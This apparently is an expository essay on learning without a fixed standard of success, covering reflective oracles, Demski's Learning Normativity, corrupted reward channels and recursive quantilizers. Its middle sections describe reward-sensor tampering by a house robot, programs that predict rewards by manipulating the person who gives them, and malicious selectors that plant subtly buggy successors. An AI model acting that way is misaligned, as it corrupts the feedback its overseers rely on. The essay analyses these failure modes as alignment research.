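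The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its mixture over the whole pool. The dominance argument does not need this condition. Meulemans and colleagues place the agent inside its own pool with a reflective oracle. This is an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. A contradiction could arise if a program queries the oracle about its own next bit and then prints the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases, so that the program prints each bit half the time and neither answer is wrong.

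With this oracle, the pool can include all computable universes as well as universes that contain the agents themselves. But no real program can replace the oracle, because the mixture would then be a computable predictor that predicts about as well as every other computable predictor, and Putnam's argument shows that no such predictor exists.

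## When the standard of success is itself open to revision

The dominance inequality compares two forecasters by log loss on one stream of bits. Choosing another loss changes the guarantee, but the scoring rule stays fixed throughout. Some learners, however, have to work out what counts as success while they learn. The main example in Demski's *Learning Normativity* is a child learning a language.

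Demski argues that children learn language without what statisticians call a gold standard, a measurement treated as the truth for a given purpose and used to judge other estimates. Speakers make mistakes, dictionaries contain misprints, and the grammar rules that adults can state don't cover every case. Nearly all children still acquire a sense of correct usage, and can use it to notice errors in the kind of speech they learned from.

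A designer who cannot write down the right score might let the machine learn it. But the machine then needs a rule for scoring its guesses about the score. The designer could let it learn that rule too, which requires yet another rule. Demski thinks each step gains something, because people can give useful feedback at every level, but each step also leaves a new rule that the designer has to get right.

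### Feedback as more bits

A defender of the universal mixture M can reply that labels, corrections and grammar rules are all data, so we can code them as bits and let M predict them.

Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 sentences as correctly or incorrectly spelled. We can score only the marks by using the conditional version of M, which receives the sentences as outside input. If the teacher errs at random on 10% of sentences, no forecaster can do better in the long run than giving the correct mark probability 0.9. The more probable mark is then always the correct one, so M can learn correct spelling from a faulty teacher.

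Systematic mistakes are different. Suppose the teacher believes that "seperate" is the correct spelling, and so wrongly marks the 100 sentences that contain the word in either spelling but marks the other 900 correctly. One program gives probability 0.9 to the mark the dictionary supports, and another gives probability 0.999 to the mark the teacher will make.

| Program | Log loss on the teacher's marks | Spelling errors |
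|---|---|---|
| Follows the dictionary | 469 bits | 0 |
| Follows the teacher | 1.4 bits | 100 |

If the program that follows the teacher is 40 bits longer, and the 100 sentences are evenly spread, its weight overtakes the other program's after about 86 sentences. M then succeeds at the task it was given, predicting the teacher's marks almost perfectly, but anyone who takes its predictions as spelling advice will learn the teacher's mistake.

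More data may help, since the teacher might look the word up and announce a correction, and M could learn to predict what the teacher will say after checking. But this only makes the corrected marks the standard M is judged by, in place of the first ones, and the corrections may contain mistakes too. Demski describes a person whose feedback gets worse just before lunch. M could learn that the marks change at that time of day, since this helps it predict them, but it can't tell from the marks alone which time of day produces the better ones.

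Treating each mark as uncertain evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Under a method called virtual evidence, a mark might multiply the odds on a spelling by nine instead of settling the question. Later marks can then outweigh a random slip. But ten marks from the teacher who prefers "seperate" multiply the odds on that spelling by about 3.5 billion. The learner also needs a way to revise its beliefs about what the marks are evidence of, which Demski calls reinterpretable feedback.

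### Two explanations of the same readings

The defender can also give the learner hypotheses about correctness as well as about feedback. Demski accepts that a Bayesian with the right prior probabilities can learn about one thing from data about another, without a gold standard. But if the prior is bad, sometimes the data cannot correct it at all.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for agents whose reward readings may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose baking a cake produces a reading of 0.3. The robot considers two explanations.

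| Activity | Reading | True reward if the shower reading is wrong | True reward if the baking reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The robot should bake if the shower reading is wrong and shower if the baking reading is wrong. Both explanations predict exactly the same readings, so no amount of data changes their relative probabilities. If the robot initially considers one eight times as likely as the other, it always will. M's pool contains distributions over readings, and the two explanations give the same distribution, so the pool doesn't distinguish them.

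The true rewards in each row sum to 1, so over 100 rounds any plan's totals under the two explanations sum to 100. A plan that does well if one explanation is true therefore does badly if the other is. Everitt and colleagues use such pairs to prove that, if any reward function and any pattern of false readings are possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall from the best plan is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

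The theorem assumes that any pattern of false readings is possible. Designers may be able to guarantee that readings taken in their laboratory are accurate, or to limit how many situations produce false ones. Such assumptions can rule out one of the explanations, but they do not come from the readings, and Everitt and colleagues show that Bayesian agents can still do very badly under fairly strong assumptions of this kind. Richer data, such as observations of a human supervisor's actions, sometimes solves the problem completely when the false readings come from systematic sensor errors.

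### Ruling out a program by decree

A teacher may object to how a program reaches its answers even if the answers look right. For example, a program might predict rewards by working out how to manipulate the person who gives them. Demski argues that feedback on answers cannot eliminate such a program, because it may predict the feedback better than other programs do. The teacher would have to reject the method itself, which *Learning Normativity* calls process-level feedback.

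A Bayesian learner can delete a hypothesis on a teacher's orders without violating probability theory, but it draws no wider lesson from the deletion. In M, the first part of a program (its prefix) can define a new programming language for the rest. All the programs with that prefix then form a family that shares rules for learning and a bias towards some hypotheses. Ideally, rejecting one member of the family would count against the others.

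In an example pool of four programs, three begin with 0, and each program of length n has weight 2⁻ⁿ.

| Program | Weight before | Weight after the teacher deletes 00 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 011 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The remaining weights sum to 3/4, so the learner divides each by 3/4 to make them sum to 1. The family's total weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but 010 and 011 each rise from 1/8 to 1/6. Program 1, which is unrelated to the deleted program, rises by the same factor.

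Ordinary evidence has less of this problem, because a shared rule that makes 00 predict badly will often make 010 and 011 predict badly too, and all three lose weight. A decree affects only the program it names, so the teacher would also have to find and delete the endless variants in M that make the same forecasts, for instance after a useless extra step.

The obvious remedy is to give the learner beliefs about which families are sound. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/5 that the family beginning with 0 is unsound, and assumes that a teacher would reject 00 with probability 0.9 if the family is unsound and 0.1 if it is sound. After the teacher rejects 00, the probability that the family is unsound rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, and the learner can lower the weights of 010 and 011. But the figures 0.9 and 0.1 are a fixed rule for interpreting the teacher. If that rule is wrong,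 the teacher needs some way to criticize it, which requires another level. Demski wants the whole process to be open to feedback, including the part that handles feedback.

In a later post, *complete feedback*, Demski suggests using a logical inductor, the reasoner whose probabilities are prices in a market of traders. The trainer could add any trader to the market, including one that works out another trader's orders and places the opposite ones. The trainer could then oppose the hypothesis that whatever the user will reward is good, a hypothesis that rewards alone cannot rule out. Demski considers this kind of access necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the trainer still has to recognize manipulative hypotheses.

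A commenter on the post objects that correcting a system in a way that increases its training loss is risky, because further training may undo the correction. In the spelling example, if the teacher's marks settle the bets, a trader who bets on "separate" loses money at every mark, even though that spelling is correct.

### Quantilizers

Demski's first attempt to make every level revisable uses quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to systems that maximize a score. A maximizer picks the highest-scoring action, even if it scores well only because the designers left something out of the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from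 a top fraction, such as the top 10%.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions is at most ten times as likely as a human to choose any given action. If a human would choose a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000, even if the faulty score ranks disasters highest. A maximizer with the same score could choose one every time. The same limit also makes the quantilizer pass up most of the benefit of unusually good actions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

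A quantilizer suits Demski's purpose because it doesn't rely completely on its score. But someone still has to supply the score, the starting distribution and the fraction, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy starting distribution would come from. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain a quantilizer when it improves itself.

Demski proposes in *Learning Normativity* that quantilizers choose the inputs of other quantilizers. Each candidate is a package containing an answer for the user, a score, a starting distribution over packages and a fraction. Each step draws three packages at random and selects a new package using the score from one, the distribution from another and the fraction from the third. Repeating the step produces a tree in which each selection uses a score, distribution and fraction from packages selected earlier.

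Demski looks for a stationary distribution over packages, one that a further step leaves unchanged. The user can then sample a package and read off its answer, since another level of judges would not change the distribution. Many stationary distributions exist, and some are useless or harmful. The learner therefore assigns probabilities to possible starting distributions and lowers the probability of those that lead to packages the user rejects. A rejection also counts against packages that tend to select the rejected one, so it has wider effects than deleting a program from M.

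### Where the first version fails

Demski thinks this design's biggest fault is that it lacks reinterpretable feedback. A fixed rule converts each piece of feedback into a change in the probabilities. The system may produce packages with a much better understanding of what the user means, but that understanding doesn't change how the system responds to the user's next correction.

Another fault arises at the top of the tree if most of the initial packages are malicious. They could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, and then disappear. Feedback against the malicious packages would not affect the stationary distribution, which no longer contains them. The user could reject them in the initial distribution, but nothing selected them, so the system would have no selector to penalize and would learn nothing general from the rejection.

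*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski posted in December 2020, replaces the packages with question-answering systems. Each can answer the user's questions, including questions about how to score other systems and which distribution to start from. Humans supply the first score and the first distribution. The first score is based on a literal reading of human feedback. The systems selected with it propose later scores, which may be based on a better understanding of the same feedback. In the spelling example, the first score would take the teacher's marks at face value. A later score could take into account the teacher's remark that a dictionary outranks any mark, and exclude the marks on "seperate".

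A commenter raises a dilemma for any such system. If the order of feedback matters, a few bad early corrections could lock in a bad way of interpreting all later feedback. If the order doesn't matter, the system apparently can't use early feedback to interpret later feedback better. Demski replies that the system could keep all feedback in one pool and restart its training whenever new feedback arrives. In the first round, it would take every item literally, whatever its date, and in each later round it would reread the whole pool with a better interpretation. He admits that constant restarting is impractical and offers it as an ideal to approximate. The commenter still suspects that the first round could lock in a bad interpretation, and the two leave the question unresolved.

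Demski also doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point, because their safety guarantee weakens with repetition. In the simplest case, each round's output serves as the next round's starting distribution. With an initial disaster rate of one in 10,000 and a top fraction of 10%, the limit on the risk rises tenfold each round, reaching one in 10 after the third. After the fourth, the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

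Later rounds might get better at detecting disasters. Demski suggests requiring each round to halve the risk, which would cap the total at twice the first round's risk. But earlier systems estimate the risk of later ones, so a single bad estimate could defeat the requirement.

Errors can also spread without malice. A round needs a good score and a good starting distribution, and Demski says its output will be poor if either is poor enough. Suppose that 99% of the systems are good, and a round produces a good one only if it draws both inputs from good systems. The proportion of good systems is then squared each round, falling to about 28% after seven rounds and about one in 30,000 after ten. To avoid this, good systems must correct the errors they inherit faster than new errors appear, and Demski has no proof that they would.

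### The program that never changes

A better defense of dominance than coding feedback as bits is that any of these systems that runs on a computer has a fixed starting program. A commenter on *Recursive Quantilizers II* makes a similar point about safety, that designers always have to specify something, even if it is only code, and could get it wrong.

This answer works for forecasts. A recursive quantilizer that forecasts the teacher's marks is another self-revising program, however often it changes its score. If the conditional mixture receives the same sentences and other feedback, its log loss on the marks exceeds the quantilizer's average loss over its random choices by at most a constant.

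The answer also shows a limit in Demski's design. Feedback can change which question-answering systems emerge, but not the quantilizing step or the rule for restarting. A teacher who objects to quantilization itself would have to rewrite the program instead of giving feedback.

But a fixed starting program does not imply a fixed standard of success. The program determines what the learner will do after every history, including when it will stop relying on the teacher's marks. We can always define a loss that the program minimizes, for example by assigning 0 to whatever the program outputs and 1 to anything else. The program can never be wrong by that loss, so we can't use the loss to judge whether a revision was an improvement.

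Suppose a learner first predicts the teacher's marks, then, halfway through, reads a dictionary and switches to reporting its verdicts. The learner's log loss on the marks rises, and M does better by continuing to follow the teacher. We could instead have M predict the learner's revised verdicts. Its total loss would then be bounded, since a program can compute those verdicts, but M would be relying on the learner's earlier choice of the dictionary over the teacher. If another learner started with the dictionary and switched to the teacher's spelling, M would predict its verdicts just as well.
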